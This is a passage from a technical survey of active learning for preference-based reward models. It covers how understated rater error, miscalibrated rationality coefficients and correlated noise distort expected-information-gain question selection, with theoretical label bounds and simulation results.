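Frazier and colleagues deal with unknown accuracy by deliberately underestimating it. They repeat each question until a statistical test guarantees a minimum accuracy for the combined answer, then update as if the accuracy were lower than that minimum.

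*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) explains why this direction is safer. Its analysis follows the odds against the true hypothesis. With two candidates, a correct answer multiplies these odds by b/(1 − b) and a wrong one by (1 − b)/b, where b is the assumed error rate. If a is the true rate, the average multiplier is

(1 − a) · b/(1 − b) + a · (1 − b)/b

This equals 1 when b = a. With a true error rate of 25%, it is 4.8 if the learner assumes 5% and 0.87 if it assumes 37%. The paper's guarantee of fast convergence requires the assumed rate to be above the true one, so that the update is not "overly aggressive". Most of the 4.8 average comes from a few unlucky runs in which wrong answers push the odds to extremes, so it doesn't mean that the learner usually fails. Since raters are right more often than not, a learner that keeps asking will still tend towards the truth.

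### Understatement that varies between questions

The learner chooses worse questions when some error rates are more understated than others. For example, a pool might contain two kinds of pairs. In a deceptive pair, a fluent answer hides a mistake, and the learner assumes a 10% error rate when the true rate is 40%. In a plain pair, it assumes 15% when the true rate is 18%. The two candidate reward functions are again equally likely and disagree about both pairs.

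| Pair | Assumed error | True error | Calculated EIG | Actual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 10% | 40% | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Plain | 15% | 18% | 0.39 bits | 0.32 bits |

The learner selects the deceptive pair, although an answer on the plain pair would provide eleven times as much information. Choosing a pair by coin toss would yield 0.17 bits on average, about six times as much as choosing by EIG.

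Asking more questions does not correct the mistake. With two candidates, a question with a lower assumed error rate scores at least as high as one with a higher rate, whatever the learner currently believes, so the learner keeps preferring deceptive pairs as long as the pool contains them. Under the 99% stopping rule, it needs a lead of three answers, asks 8.1 questions on average and picks the wrong candidate 23% of the time. If it had only plain pairs and still assumed a 15% error rate, it would also need a lead of three, but would ask 4.6 questions on average and pick the wrong candidate 1% of the time.

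Picking the maximum favours overrated questions because a question can rank first either by being informative or by having an inflated estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The gap grows with the number of options. Suppose every question is worth 0.19 bits and the estimates are independent and normally distributed around this value, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of ten estimates is then about 0.27 bits on average, and the highest of 22,500, the size of the pools that Shen and colleagues used, is about 0.39.

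If questions differ greatly in true value and the errors in the estimates are small, the question with the highest estimate will usually still be a good one. Selection performs badly when the overstatement varies more across questions than the true value does, especially when the least informative questions are the most overstated.

Checking the assumed error rate on ordinary pairs gives little protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that an optimizer can exploit a model's errors even if the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, and even if a separately trained model evaluates the result. In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could raise employment above the level from random assignment, but the standard model-based method reported gains of around 60%.

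The same can happen with rater error. Suppose 1% of a pool of 22,500 pairs are deceptive and the rest are plain. An audit of random pairs would find an error rate of about 18%, which might seem close enough to the 15% the model assumes. But the 225 deceptive pairs would still rank first, and raters would err on 40% of them.

If designers took error rates from raters' confidence, the hard–easy effect, discussed later, would produce this uneven understatement, because overconfidence would understate the error most on the questions where raters err most. Raters could still be less confident on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose they report 75% confidence on one type of question and are right 60% of the time, and report 85% on an easier type and are right 90% of the time. If the candidates are evenly matched on both, the EIG calculated from confidence is 0.19 bits for the hard question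 and 0.39 for the easy one. The learner ranks the questions correctly, but it rates the easy one as twice as informative when it is actually 18 times as informative.

A small difference in the learner's prior can then reverse the ranking. If the easy question is about a second feature of the reward, for which the learner's prior odds are nine to one, its calculated EIG falls to 0.15 bits, below the hard question's 0.19. The actual values are 0.21 bits for the easy question and 0.03 for the hard one.

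### Harm to choosing and harm to updating

The deceptive pair takes the place of a better question, and its answer moves the learner's beliefs too far. A method may protect against only one of these harms, so Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, classify methods by whether they are robust in design, in inference or in both.

To compare the two harms, we can measure the learner's progress by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the true candidate. At even odds this is −1. If the assumed error rate is right, the average rise after an answer equals the EIG. If the learner assumes a rate a and the true rate is t, the average change is

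1 + (1 − t) log₂(1 − a) + t log₂ a

The next table combines each choice of pair with each way of updating.

| | Updates with true error rate | Updates with assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the deceptive pair | +0.03 bits | −0.42 bits |
| Asks about the plain pair | +0.32 bits | +0.32 bits |

The learner loses 0.29 bits by choosing the deceptive pair, even if it then gives the answer its proper weight. It loses a further 0.45 bits if it updates with the wrong error rate, which leaves it worse off on average than if it had not asked. On the plain pair, it would lose less than 0.01 bits by using the wrong rate. The two losses compound because the learner selects the pairs on which the wrong rate does the most harm.

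In the first example, every question had the same error rate, so understating it initially harms only the learner's updating, not its choice of questions. The learner expects to gain 0.71 bits from its first answer. It could gain 0.19 bits by weighting the answer correctly, but it gives the answer too much weight and loses 0.14 bits on average. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) separated the two harms in simulation by changing the assumed noise while holding the distribution of questions fixed.

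Neither harm shows up in the learner's own records. After any answer on the deceptive pair, the learner gives one candidate 90% and the other 10%, so the entropy of its beliefs falls from 1 bit to 0.47, exactly as forecast, whether or not the answer was right. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, call this kind of measure self-referential because it is calculated as if the assumed model were true. They consider EIG particularly fragile because it uses the same assumed model both to forecast the answers and to update the beliefs.

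Repeated labels would expose the understated rater error. If two raters judged the same deceptive pair independently, the learner would predict an 18% chance of disagreement, but the actual chance would be 48%. A learner that asks about each pair only once can't observe this difference.

### Setting the rationality coefficient too high

Under the Bradley–Terry model, overestimating the rationality coefficient β alone makes the learner understate rater error by different amounts for different pairs, even when no pairs are deceptive. Suppose the true β is 1 but the learner assumes 5. For each pair, the learner considers two reward gaps of equal size and opposite sign equally likely. For a gap of size g, the learner assumes an error rate of 1/(1 + exp(5g)), while the true rate is 1/(1 + exp(g)).

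| Possible gaps | Assumed error | True error | Calculated EIG | Actual information | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 38% | 48% | 0.04 bits | 0.002 bits | 24 |
| ±0.5 | 8% | 38% | 0.61 bits | 0.04 bits | 14 |
| ±2 | 0.005% | 12% | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 2.1 |

The learner estimates that the pair with gaps of ±2 is about 1.6 times as informative as the pair with gaps of ±0.5, but the true ratio is about 11. The overstatement is largest for close pairs because information grows with the square of β when the reward gap is small. A β that is five times too high can overstate the information in a close comparison by a factor of up to 25. On a wide gap, the 1-bit ceiling keeps the overstatement smaller. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives the square rule for a model in which β represents how much attention a rater gives to a comparison.

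Both values of β rank the pair with the wider gap first when everything else is equal. But if the learner already has nine-to-one odds on the sign of the wider gap, the EIG it calculates for that pair with the inflated β drops from 1.00 to 0.47 bits, below the closer pair's 0.61. The learner then switches to the closer pair, although the wider one actually still offers 0.19 bits and the closer one only 0.04. An inflated β thus makes the learner switch too early from clear questions to ones that raters can barely answer.

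A β that is correct for ordinary pairs can still understate rater error when the two items are very different. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that a constant noise parameter makes the model favour items that are far apart. Their own model assumes, without measuring it, that people are also unreliable when two items are too different to have a common basis for comparison.

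Their model represents the user and the items as points in the same space. The user prefers the nearer item, and the noise grows with the items' distance from the user. For a user one unit from the midpoint between two items on a line, with the noise parameter at 0.3 (one of the values they tested), the error rate is 3% if each item is one unit from the midpoint. It rises to 29% if each item is either a tenth of a unit or ten units from the midpoint.

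A Bradley–Terry learner can understate rater error even with the right β of 1. If the score gap between two answers could be +6 or −6, the learner assumes a 0.25% error rate and calculates an EIG of 0.98 bits. But if the answers are so different that raters err 30% of the time, a label carries 0.12 bits. That is about a quarter of what the pair with gaps of ±2 offers, yet the learner still selects the ±6 pair first.

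### When a wrong coefficient only rescales the reward

In the Bradley–Terry example, the possible gaps stayed fixed while β changed. A reward model that is free to scale its rewards can compensate for the wrong β, here by fitting a gap of 2 as a gap of 0.4. Every EIG the learner calculates from the fitted gaps is then correct, and only the units of the reward have changed.

Choices can't show whether this has happened, because they depend only on the product of β and the reward gap. In Xing's model, a product of 0.5 could come from a small gap that raters judge carefully or from a large gap that they barely notice.

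*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the reward's scale by requiring the weights of the reward's components to add up to 1. Sufficiently varied choices then determine the weights and β separately. If a designer fixes the scale in this way and also sets β by hand, the model can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, so it really does understate rater error in the earlier examples.

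The rescaling also fails, wholly or in part, when the learner has a fixed prior or a regularizer (a penalty on large rewards). Suppose the learner's prior puts reward gaps at around 1 in size, so it subtracts g²/2 from the log-probability of the data, where g is the fitted gap. With u = βg, the penalty is u²/(2β²), so raising β from 1 to 5 makes it 25 times weaker for a given u. If three raters all prefer the same answer, the best-fitting u is 0.88 at β = 1 and 3.13 at β = 5, and the predicted probability that a fourth rater will agree is 71% in the first case and 96% in the second.

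Shrinking the expected gap to 0.2 would restore the original penalty, but the designer would have to know that β was wrong. With enough data, the labels eventually outweigh the penalty, but a learner that selects its own questions makes its first selections when it has few labels and the penalty matters most.

**Raters with different coefficients.** A common multiplier changes only the units of reward, but multipliers that vary can also change the ranking, which rescaling cannot correct. In Xing's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer the best answer to the middle one 60% of the time, the best to the worst 60% of the time, and the middle to the worst 88% of the time. The majority is correct for every pair. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks the middle answer first, because its large margin over the worst answer raises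 its fitted reward.

Xing analysed 31,854 trials of a perceptual task, rather than a preference task, in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Across raters, the fitted β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, which corresponds to error rates of 39% and 6% respectively on the smallest non-zero gap.

Xing also examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found that giving each model a single score could not account for all the win rates. The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison for the best set of scores, and combining different prompts and voters could also have caused it. Varying β may therefore have little effect on rankings fitted to such pooled votes, although a learner that weights every answer by the same β will still give some raters too much weight.

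No single change of scale can reproduce the choices of a rater who sometimes answers at random. If the true β is 1 and, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, raters answer at random 10% of the time, they choose the better answer 61% of the time at a gap of 0.5 and 95% of the time at a gap of 6. A Bradley–Terry model without random answers would have to multiply the first gap by 0.90 and the second by 0.48 to match these frequencies.

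This matters when a learner infers a wide gap from narrower ones. Suppose three answers are each 3 units better than the next. Raters err 9% of the time on neighbouring answers, and a model that matches this rate predicts a 1% error rate between the best and the worst, but the real rate is 5%. If the learner is still unsure which of those two is better, it calculates an EIG of 0.92 bits for comparing them, while a rater's judgment actually provides 0.70 bits. Free scaling has corrected the error rate for the neighbouring pairs, which were labelled, but not for the extreme pair, which the learner asks about next.

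If the training target is the rater's stated probability, the reward model fits the exaggeration directly. Rescaling the rewards could correct this only if every rater inflated the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong) by the same factor. Under the hard–easy effect, the factor varies with difficulty. In the earlier example, raters who report 75% on a hard question and are right 60% of the time inflate the log-odds 2.7 times, while those who report 85% on an easy question and are right 90% of the time shrink them by about a fifth. The fitted reward gap for the hard pair is then 63% of the gap for the easy pair, when it should be 18%.

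*ResponseRank* (2025) learns from comparisons ranked by preference strength, so exaggerating that strength does no harm if the ranking stays the same. But if raters report more confidence on a deceptive pair than on a plain one, the ranking is wrong.

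## What active-learning theory guarantees when labellers are unreliable

Learning theory addresses how many labels a learner needs in total, and how many fewer it needs if it chooses its own questions, even when raters err. The baseline is passive learning, in which the learner gets labels on randomly drawn pairs. Active and passive learners both aim for an excess error of at most ε, which means that the fitted model's error rate in predicting raters' choices is at most ε higher than that of the best model the learner could have picked.

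Suppose raters like an answer to include a worked example, but only if it adds fewer than a certain number of words. The learner has to find that number using pairs that differ only in how many words the example adds. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this kind of threshold to illustrate the benefit of active learning. If raters never err, the number of labels a passive learner needs is proportional to 1/ε, while binary search needs about log(1/ε).

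*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proves or collects bounds for several kinds of rater error. The table applies them to a single threshold and omits constants and extra logarithmic factors. Its last column, which sets ε to 0.01 and both e and η to 25%, is a guide to the ratio within each row, not a labelling budget.

| Rater error | Passive labels | Active labels | Passive and active at ε = 0.01 |
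|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/ε | log₂(1/ε) | 100 and 7 |
| Constant at e, or never above e | 1/((1 − 2e)ε) | log₂(1/ε)/(1 − 2e)² | 200 and 27 |
| Rising steadily to 50% at a tie | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε | 1,000 and 100 |
| Arbitrary, with lowest achievable error η | η/ε² | η²/ε² | 2,500 and 625 |

### Errors that stay below one half

In the simplest noise model, every label is wrong with the same probability e. Massart's condition lets the error rate differ between pairs, up to a bound e below one half. In either case, the learner can repeat each question until one answer is clearly ahead, then continue the binary search as if raters never erred. The number of labels needed per question is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 4 when e is 25% and 100 when e is 45%.

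Errors of this kind multiply the number of labels needed at each step but don't change the number of steps, so active learning keeps its exponential saving. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) describes the number of questions as "essentially unchanged", up to constant and logarithmic factors. Those constants still affect the labelling budget. A designer who assumes a 5% error rate when the true rate is 25% budgets for less than a third of the labels that active learning needs, and a little over half of those that passive learning needs.

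Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's error rate approaches 50% as the reward gap closes, so a pool that contains near-ties violates Massart's condition. Binary search makes this worse because each step brings the questions closer to the threshold, where the two answers are tied.

### Errors that rise near a tie

Tsybakov's condition allows error rates up to 50%, but the share of pairs with an error rate within γ of 50% can be at most a constant times γ^(α/(1 − α)), where α lies between 0 and 1 and a higher α means fewer such pairs. Passive learning of a threshold then needs about 1/ε^(2 − α) labels, and active learning needs about 1/ε^(2 − 2α).

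The Bradley–Terry model typically corresponds to α = 1/2. Near a tie, the difference between its error rate and 50% is proportional to the reward gap, so α is 1/2 if the share of pairs with a gap below g is proportional to g for small g. In this case, shown in the third row of the table, active learning still needs only a tenth as many labels as passive learning at ε = 0.01. But the saving is no longer exponential, because the questions that would locate the threshold are the ones raters answer least accurately.

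The same calculation shows that overestimating the rationality coefficient β makes the labelling budget too small. For a given excess error, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/β in active learning and 1/√β in passive learning. If a designer assumes a β of 5 and the true value is 1, active learning needs five times as many labels as planned, and passive learning needs 2.2 times as many.

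Hanneke and Yang's method estimates the noise from the answers. It groups similar questions, asks within a group until the majority answer is clear, and stops asking about groups that use too many labels. This loses little accuracy, because when the answers are nearly tied, the wrong prediction fails only slightly more often than the right one. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) allows the fitted model to output no prediction when the labels are close to a coin toss. This restores an exponential reduction in the number of labels needed and avoids the "noise-seeking" behaviour described in the paper as common in active learning.

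### Errors of any kind

The agnostic setting assumes only that the best model in the class mispredicts a fraction η of the labels. The errors can fall anywhere, and no available model has to be right. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that an active learner in this setting may need on the order of η²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford raised this lower bound to dη²/ε² in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008). Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of questions for which the class contains a model matching every possible combination of answers. For a reward that is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, d is 4,096.

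The proof constructs a hard case, which is easy to restate in terms of comparisons. With η at 20% and ε at 2%, 52% of the comparisons are of one easy kind, on which raters always agree. The other 48% are spread over d − 1 kinds of near-tie, on which raters choose the better answer 58% of the time. Finding the better answer for one kind of near-tie takes a number of labels proportional to 1/0.083², or 144, where 0.083 is the raters' margin over chance. An active learner can skip the easy comparisons, but it still needs that many labels for each kind of near-tie. Passive learning needs about dη/ε² labels here, so active learning reduces the number of labels by a factor of 1/η, or five.

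Near-ties alone are enough to produce the bound, even though raters in this case are right more often than not on every kind of comparison and the class contains the correct ranking.

Underestimating η affects active learning more than passive learning because the bound for active learning grows with the square of η, while the one for passive learning grows in proportion to η. If designers expect an η of 5% and it is 25%, the active-learning bound grows 25-fold and the passive-learning bound fivefold, so the advantage of choosing questions shrinks from a factor of 20 to a factor of 4. These bounds show how the number of labels needed grows, but they are a poor guide to the absolute number. With 4,096 features, an η of 25% and an ε of 5%, the constant in the proof is small enough that the bound rules out reliable success only below about 1,600 labels.

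For years, theorists could prove that a reduction of this size was possible for only some classes of model. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that it is possible for every class, in the leading term of the number of labels needed. Choosing questions can therefore reduce the number of labels needed even when no model in the class is right. But the result applies to an algorithm designed for that purpose, and does not guarantee the same for a learner that maximizes EIG under a fixed error model.

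Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a safe method in which the learner requests each label with a probability p, which is higher when the models it hasn't ruled out would incur very different losses on that example. It then gives the label a weight of 1/p, so a label requested with probability 0.2 counts five times. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on randomly drawn examples, and the learner converges to the best model in the class without any assumed error rate. In a test on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s, it needed less than a third of the labels to match a passive learner.

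### Noisy binary search, step by step

In 1963, Michael Horstein devised probabilistic bisection, the median-based search from the earlier examples, to send messages over an unreliable channel. Suppose the acceptable length in the worked example is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 words, and raters have a 25% chance of answering each question wrongly.

1. The learner asks about the median of its beliefs, a pair in which the example adds 500 words. The rater prefers the longer answer, which suggests a threshold above 500.
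2. The learner multiplies the probability of every position above 500 by 1.5 and of every position below by 0.5. It now gives 75% to the upper half, and the median moves to 667.
3. At 667 words the rater prefers the shorter answer. The learner multiplies the positions below 667 by 1.5 and those above by 0.5. That leaves 37.5% below 500, 37.5% between 500 and 667, and 25% above 667.
4. The next question is at the new median, 556 words.

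By now, ordinary binary search would have narrowed the range to between 500 and 667, and it could never recover if the first answer was wrong. Probabilistic bisection still gives values below 500 more than a third of the probability.

Asking about the median of the learner's beliefs splits them evenly, so with a constant error rate it is also the question with the highest EIG. If raters err 25% of the time, each answer provides 0.19 bits. Locating the threshold within a 10-word interval takes 6.6 bits, or about 35 questions, compared with 7 if raters never erred. A learner that assumes a 5% error rate would predict about 9. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) derives a lower bound on the number of questions that depends only on the noise, and a scheme that matches this bound asymptotically when the set of possible questions is rich enough.

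Horstein's update uses the exact error rate, but Robert Nowak's guarantee in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* requires only an assumed rate that is above the true one and below one half. If raters err at most 30% of the time, the learner could assume 35%. An overconfident rater's own estimate of 10% would be too low.

Neither version handles Bradley–Terry errors on its own, because the error probability approaches one half near the threshold, so no bound below one half covers every question. Frazier and colleagues address this by repeating each question, but the learner needs more repeats as the search nears the threshold.

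### Where greedy information gain fails

Greedy EIG is at its best in bisection, where there is one unknown threshold and errors are independent. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) proved in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that it can be far from optimal when several answers share a source of error.

The construction can be pictured as a labelling fault. Ten comparisons each divide 1,024 equally likely reward functions in half, like the ten digits of a binary number. The rater's two answer buttons are swapped with probability one half, and this is the only source of error. One check question with an obvious answer would reveal whether they are swapped, so eleven questions identify the reward.

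Greedy EIG never finds this plan because it scores each question by what its answer alone would reveal about the reward. The check question scores zero because it concerns only the buttons. Each of the ten comparisons also scores zero because, until the learner knows about the swap, both answers are equally likely under every reward function. Questions that test one reward function at a time and are unaffected by the swap score 0.011 bits each, so the learner asks those instead and needs about 512 on average.

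This is consistent with the guarantee of Bıyık and colleagues that greedy selection gathers most of the available information. Such a guarantee requires answers to be independent once the reward is known, and the swap violates that requirement.

Counting information about the buttons as well would solve this example, since all eleven questions would then score a full bit. But a learner that scores questions by all the information they provide can waste questions on distinctions that don't matter. Golovin and colleagues give a case in which all hypotheses but one lead to the same decision. Each question tests a single hypothesis, and all score equally, although only the question about the exception affects the decision. With 1,000 hypotheses, the learner may ask roughly 500 questions when only one is needed.

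Equivalence class edge cutting (EC²) combines each reward function with each possible pattern of errors. It draws an edge between any two combinations that call for different decisions and weights the edge by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge when it rules out at least one end. The learner asks the question it expects to cut the most weight.

In the button example, the check question and each of the ten comparisons cut three quarters of the weight, while testing a single reward function cuts about 0.3%. EC² therefore finishes in eleven questions. In general, it needs on average at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the optimal strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely combination. That factor is about 16 here, so EC² does much better than its guarantee.

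EC² depends on a correct model of the rater's errors. Suppose the designer assumes the buttons are not swapped because the rater seems so sure. If they are swapped, the ten comparisons leave the learner certain of a reward function that predicts the opposite of the rater's actual preference in every comparison. EC² cannot prevent this, because it has no edges to the combinations of reward function and swapped buttons that the designer left out.

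With independent random errors, even labelling the whole pool leaves some doubt about the reward (*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, 2016). The goal of EC² is then to reach the decision the learner would have made with every label in the pool.

Under ordinary noise, greedy EIG does much better than its worst case. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between lotteries, with errors that followed the Bradley–Terry formula at β = 1, and tried to identify which of four economic theories had produced the choices. Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than random questions, EIG did better than random, and a fast approximation to EC² did better than EIG. When the parameters of the theories were also uncertain, EIG did marginally better than the approximation. The learner knew the formula for the errors in these simulations, so they do not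 test what happens when it underestimates how often people make errors.

### Raters who may decline to answer

Binary search can also use a rater's refusal to answer as evidence. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, assume that labellers abstain more often as a question gets closer to the threshold. In the worked-example case, frequent abstentions at 500 words and few at 250 suggest that the threshold is closer to 500.

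Their algorithm asks repeatedly at the quarter, half and three-quarter points of the current range, which are 250, 500 and 750 words at the start. It discards the bottom quarter of the range if raters at 250 words clearly prefer the longer answer, or if they answer clearly more often at 250 than at 500. The rule for the top quarter mirrors this. Fourteen rounds narrow a 1,000-word range to about 18 words. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how often raters err or abstain, because it keeps asking until a difference is statistically significant.

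Abstentions can be more informative than labels. Suppose that, close to the threshold, the chance of getting an answer and the rater's advantage over a coin toss are both proportional to the distance from the threshold. Let ε now be the permitted error in the threshold's position, as a fraction of the range. A learner that uses only the labels needs about 1/ε³ questions, while one that uses the abstentions needs about 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, that is a million questions versus 100, again ignoring constants.

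The conditions set out by Yan and colleagues allow some inferences about a rater who abstains too rarely, although they do not study overconfidence. If the rater never abstains, the learner has only labels to work from and needs about 1/ε² questions. At ε = 0.01 that is 10,000 questions, 100 times as many as with an ideal abstainer. A rater who abstains more often near the threshold, but still answers 60% of exact ties, is little better at high precision. The large reduction in questions depends on answers becoming rare near the threshold, and this rater's answering rate barely changes there. In both cases the algorithm still finds the threshold, but it needs more questions.

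Overconfidence that peaks on the hardest questions could do more damage. Suppose the threshold is at 200 words, and raters answer confidently at 250 but often abstain at 500. This is the reverse of the pattern the guarantee requires, so the algorithm would infer that the threshold is closer to 500 than to 250, discard everything below 250 and never return to it. Christiano and colleagues' "cannot compare" button would carry the same risk if a learner took its use as a sign that the two options were close.

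### Which premises hold for preference labels

If five raters each err independently on 25% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they all prefer the same fluent but wrong answers on 25% of pairs, the majority is wrong on 25%, and adding more such raters doesn't help. Preference labels are probably between these extremes, since slips are individual but many raters share a taste for length or an assertive tone. Averaging over similar questions, as Hanneke and Yang's method does, fails in the same way when the bias affects all of those questions.

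Under the constant, Massart and Tsybakov noise conditions, the true answer is whichever one raters choose more than half the time. If most raters prefer a fluent falsehood, a learner that satisfies every theorem here will converge on that falsehood. The agnostic bounds have the same limitation because they measure error against the raters' labels.

Noisy binary search assumes that each time a question is repeated, the error in the answer is independent of earlier errors. A rater who sees the same pair twice may remember the first answer or misread the text in the same way, so repeated answers from one person can look more reliable than they are. Using new raters fits the assumption better, although their answers also reflect differences in taste as well as error. Hanneke and Yang assume the opposite extreme, that asking for the same label again adds no information.

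Overconfidence most directly threatens the premise that the noise has a **known bound**. Horstein's update, Nowak's bound and EC² all assume a figure or model for rater error, and one based on overconfident raters' confidence reports would understate that error. Even an accurate average error rate isn't enough for Nowak's guarantee, because the bound must hold on every question the learner might ask. The importance-weighted learner and Yan and colleagues' algorithm don't need a figure for rater error.

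The theorems closest to reward-model training assume that the formula for labelling errors is correct. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) assumes that a logistic model generates the labels. If any algorithm can then learn with a number of labels that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), the paper's algorithm can too. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives a guarantee for choosing the correct winner in every pair in the pool, assuming that the link function, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, is correct and that no pair is exactly tied. The number of labels needed depends mostly on the closest pairs. If the learner had to settle each pair from its own labels, a gap of 0.1 would take about 80 times as many labels as a gap of 1.

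When the model is a threshold, each answer also settles many other questions, but in the worst case this doesn't hold for a reward with thousands of weights. Hanneke and Yang measure this difference with the star number, which is the size of the largest set of questions for which some model in the class has alternatives that each change the answer to exactly one question in the set. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for linear models with two or more features. When it is infinite and errors stay below a fixed bound, the number of labels needed grows as fast with 1/ε for active learning as for passive learning, unless one makes assumptions about which pairs occur.

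Hanneke and Yang's bounds show that the smaller saving under Bradley–Terry errors, where α = 1/2, is the same for every class with a finite VC dimension, so the factor of ten at ε = 0.01 does not depend on having a simple threshold. The number of labels needed still grows with the VC dimension, which is very large for a neural network.

Except for the work on abstention, these theorems model wrong labels but not how certain raters say they are. They do not describe how a designer or an algorithm converts that stated certainty into an assumed error rate.

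## Simulations of information-gain selection with a wrong model

In a simulation, researchers set the truth, so they can measure exactly how far a learner ends up from it. Sloman and colleagues used simulations to find out when questions chosen by expected information gain (EIG) lead to worse predictions than random questions. They looked for active learning bias, the extra prediction error that arises because the chosen questions do not represent the cases that matter. They divided the learner's prediction loss by the loss of the best model it could have picked, then subtracted 1, so a value of 0.2 means the learner's loss was 20% higher than that model's.

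### A line fitted to a curve

In the first simulations, which have no rater, the learner picks a value of x between 0 and 100, observes a number y, and fits a polynomial. The true relation is a quadratic curve plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 100, and the learner assumes the right amount of noise. After 100 observations, its predictions are scored on 100 random points. Sloman and colleagues ran this 1,000 times for each type of polynomial.

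When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, which can both match the truth, EIG reduced the loss faster than random questions did, and the two methods ended with the same loss. When the learner fitted a straight line, EIG ended with a higher loss than random questions.

This can happen when a learner fits a straight line to a quadratic curve. The question with the highest EIG is always at one end of the range, where a change in the line's slope makes the most difference, so the learner ends up with the line that joins the two ends of the curve. For any quadratic, this line's mean squared distance from the curve is six times that of the best possible line, which random questions would eventually find. Further questions at the ends only make the learner more confident in the wrong line.

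In this kind of regression, the EIG of a question does not depend on earlier answers, so the learner could choose all its questions in advance, and a larger mismatch between model and truth cannot lead it to worse ones. Sloman and colleagues still found more active learning bias in runs with a larger mismatch, because unrepresentative questions do more harm when the model is further from the truth. With preference comparisons, earlier answers do affect the EIG, so a wrong model can also lead the learner to worse questions.

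### Raising the assumed noise

Sloman and colleagues then raised the learner's assumed noise from 100 to 1,000 and left the true noise at 100. The active learning bias disappeared, and EIG and random question selection produced almost the same final loss.

The higher figure could have helped by changing which questions the learner asked or how it used the answers. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a control in which the learner received the questions selected under the old figure of 100 but used 1,000 when it fitted the line. The bias fell by almost as much as before, so nearly all the benefit came from how the learner used the answers.

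Part of that benefit comes from how the simulation scores predictions. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each test point, so a prediction that misses by d adds d²/(2σ²), where σ is the assumed noise. A miss of 200 adds 2 to the loss when σ is 100 but only 0.02 when σ is 1,000, so with the larger σ a good line and a bad one score almost the same. The learner's predictions have become less certain, but its line may be no closer to the curve. Sloman and colleagues likewise attribute the effect almost entirely to the wider spread of the predictions.

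Assuming too much noise also has a drawback. Sloman and colleagues measure mismatch as the extra loss from using the best available model instead of the truth. Raising the assumed noise cut the largest mismatch in any run from 4.44 to 1.85, but noise that is ten times too high produces a mismatch of 1.81 by itself, even if the model's curve is exactly right. Raising it therefore helps when the curve is badly wrong and hurts when it is nearly right. The researchers recommend the change to users who cannot find a better model, but warn that it weakens the conclusions they can draw from limited data.

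In a smaller set of simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the learner fitted a logistic model with a straight-line predictor, although the true relationship was curved. Raising the assumed noise reduced the bias but never eliminated it.

### Simulated choices between gambles

In the simulation closest to preference comparisons, simulated people choose between a gamble and a certain payoff of zero. The gamble wins an amount G with probability p and otherwise loses an amount L. Sloman and colleagues generated 200 such gambles, let the learner select 100 questions, and tested its predictions on all 200 gambles. They repeated this 1,000 times.

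The learner assumes expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

and α, the only unknown, sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. A person accepts the gamble with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βV)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with V as the reward gap, and both the learner and the simulated people start with a rationality coefficient β of 1.

When the simulated people also followed expected utility theory, the model learned faster with questions chosen by EIG than with random questions, and reached the same final loss. The researchers then generated choices from prospect theory, which describes real decisions better. It multiplies losses by a loss-aversion factor, here between 1 and 2, and replaces each probability with a distorted decision weight. With these choices, the final loss was systematically higher for EIG than for random questions.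 Runs with a larger mismatch generally had more bias, though the relation was weaker than in the regression.

The next table shows the mismatch for three gambles with even odds. The figures are calculated from the two theories, with α and the probability distortion both set to 0.5 and the loss-aversion factor set to 1.5.

| Gamble | Accepted under expected utility | Accepted under prospect theory |
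|---|---|---|
| Win 10 or lose 10 | 50% | 33% |
| Win 20 or lose 5 | 75% | 62% |
| Win 5 or lose 20 | 25% | 13% |

The learner predicts that people will depart from its ranking 25% of the time on both the second and third gambles, but the true rates are 38% and 13%, respectively. Lowering β would raise both predicted rates, so no single β fits both gambles. Responses to the first gamble would reveal the loss aversion, but every value of α predicts a 50% chance of acceptance, so its EIG is zero and the learner has no reason to select it.

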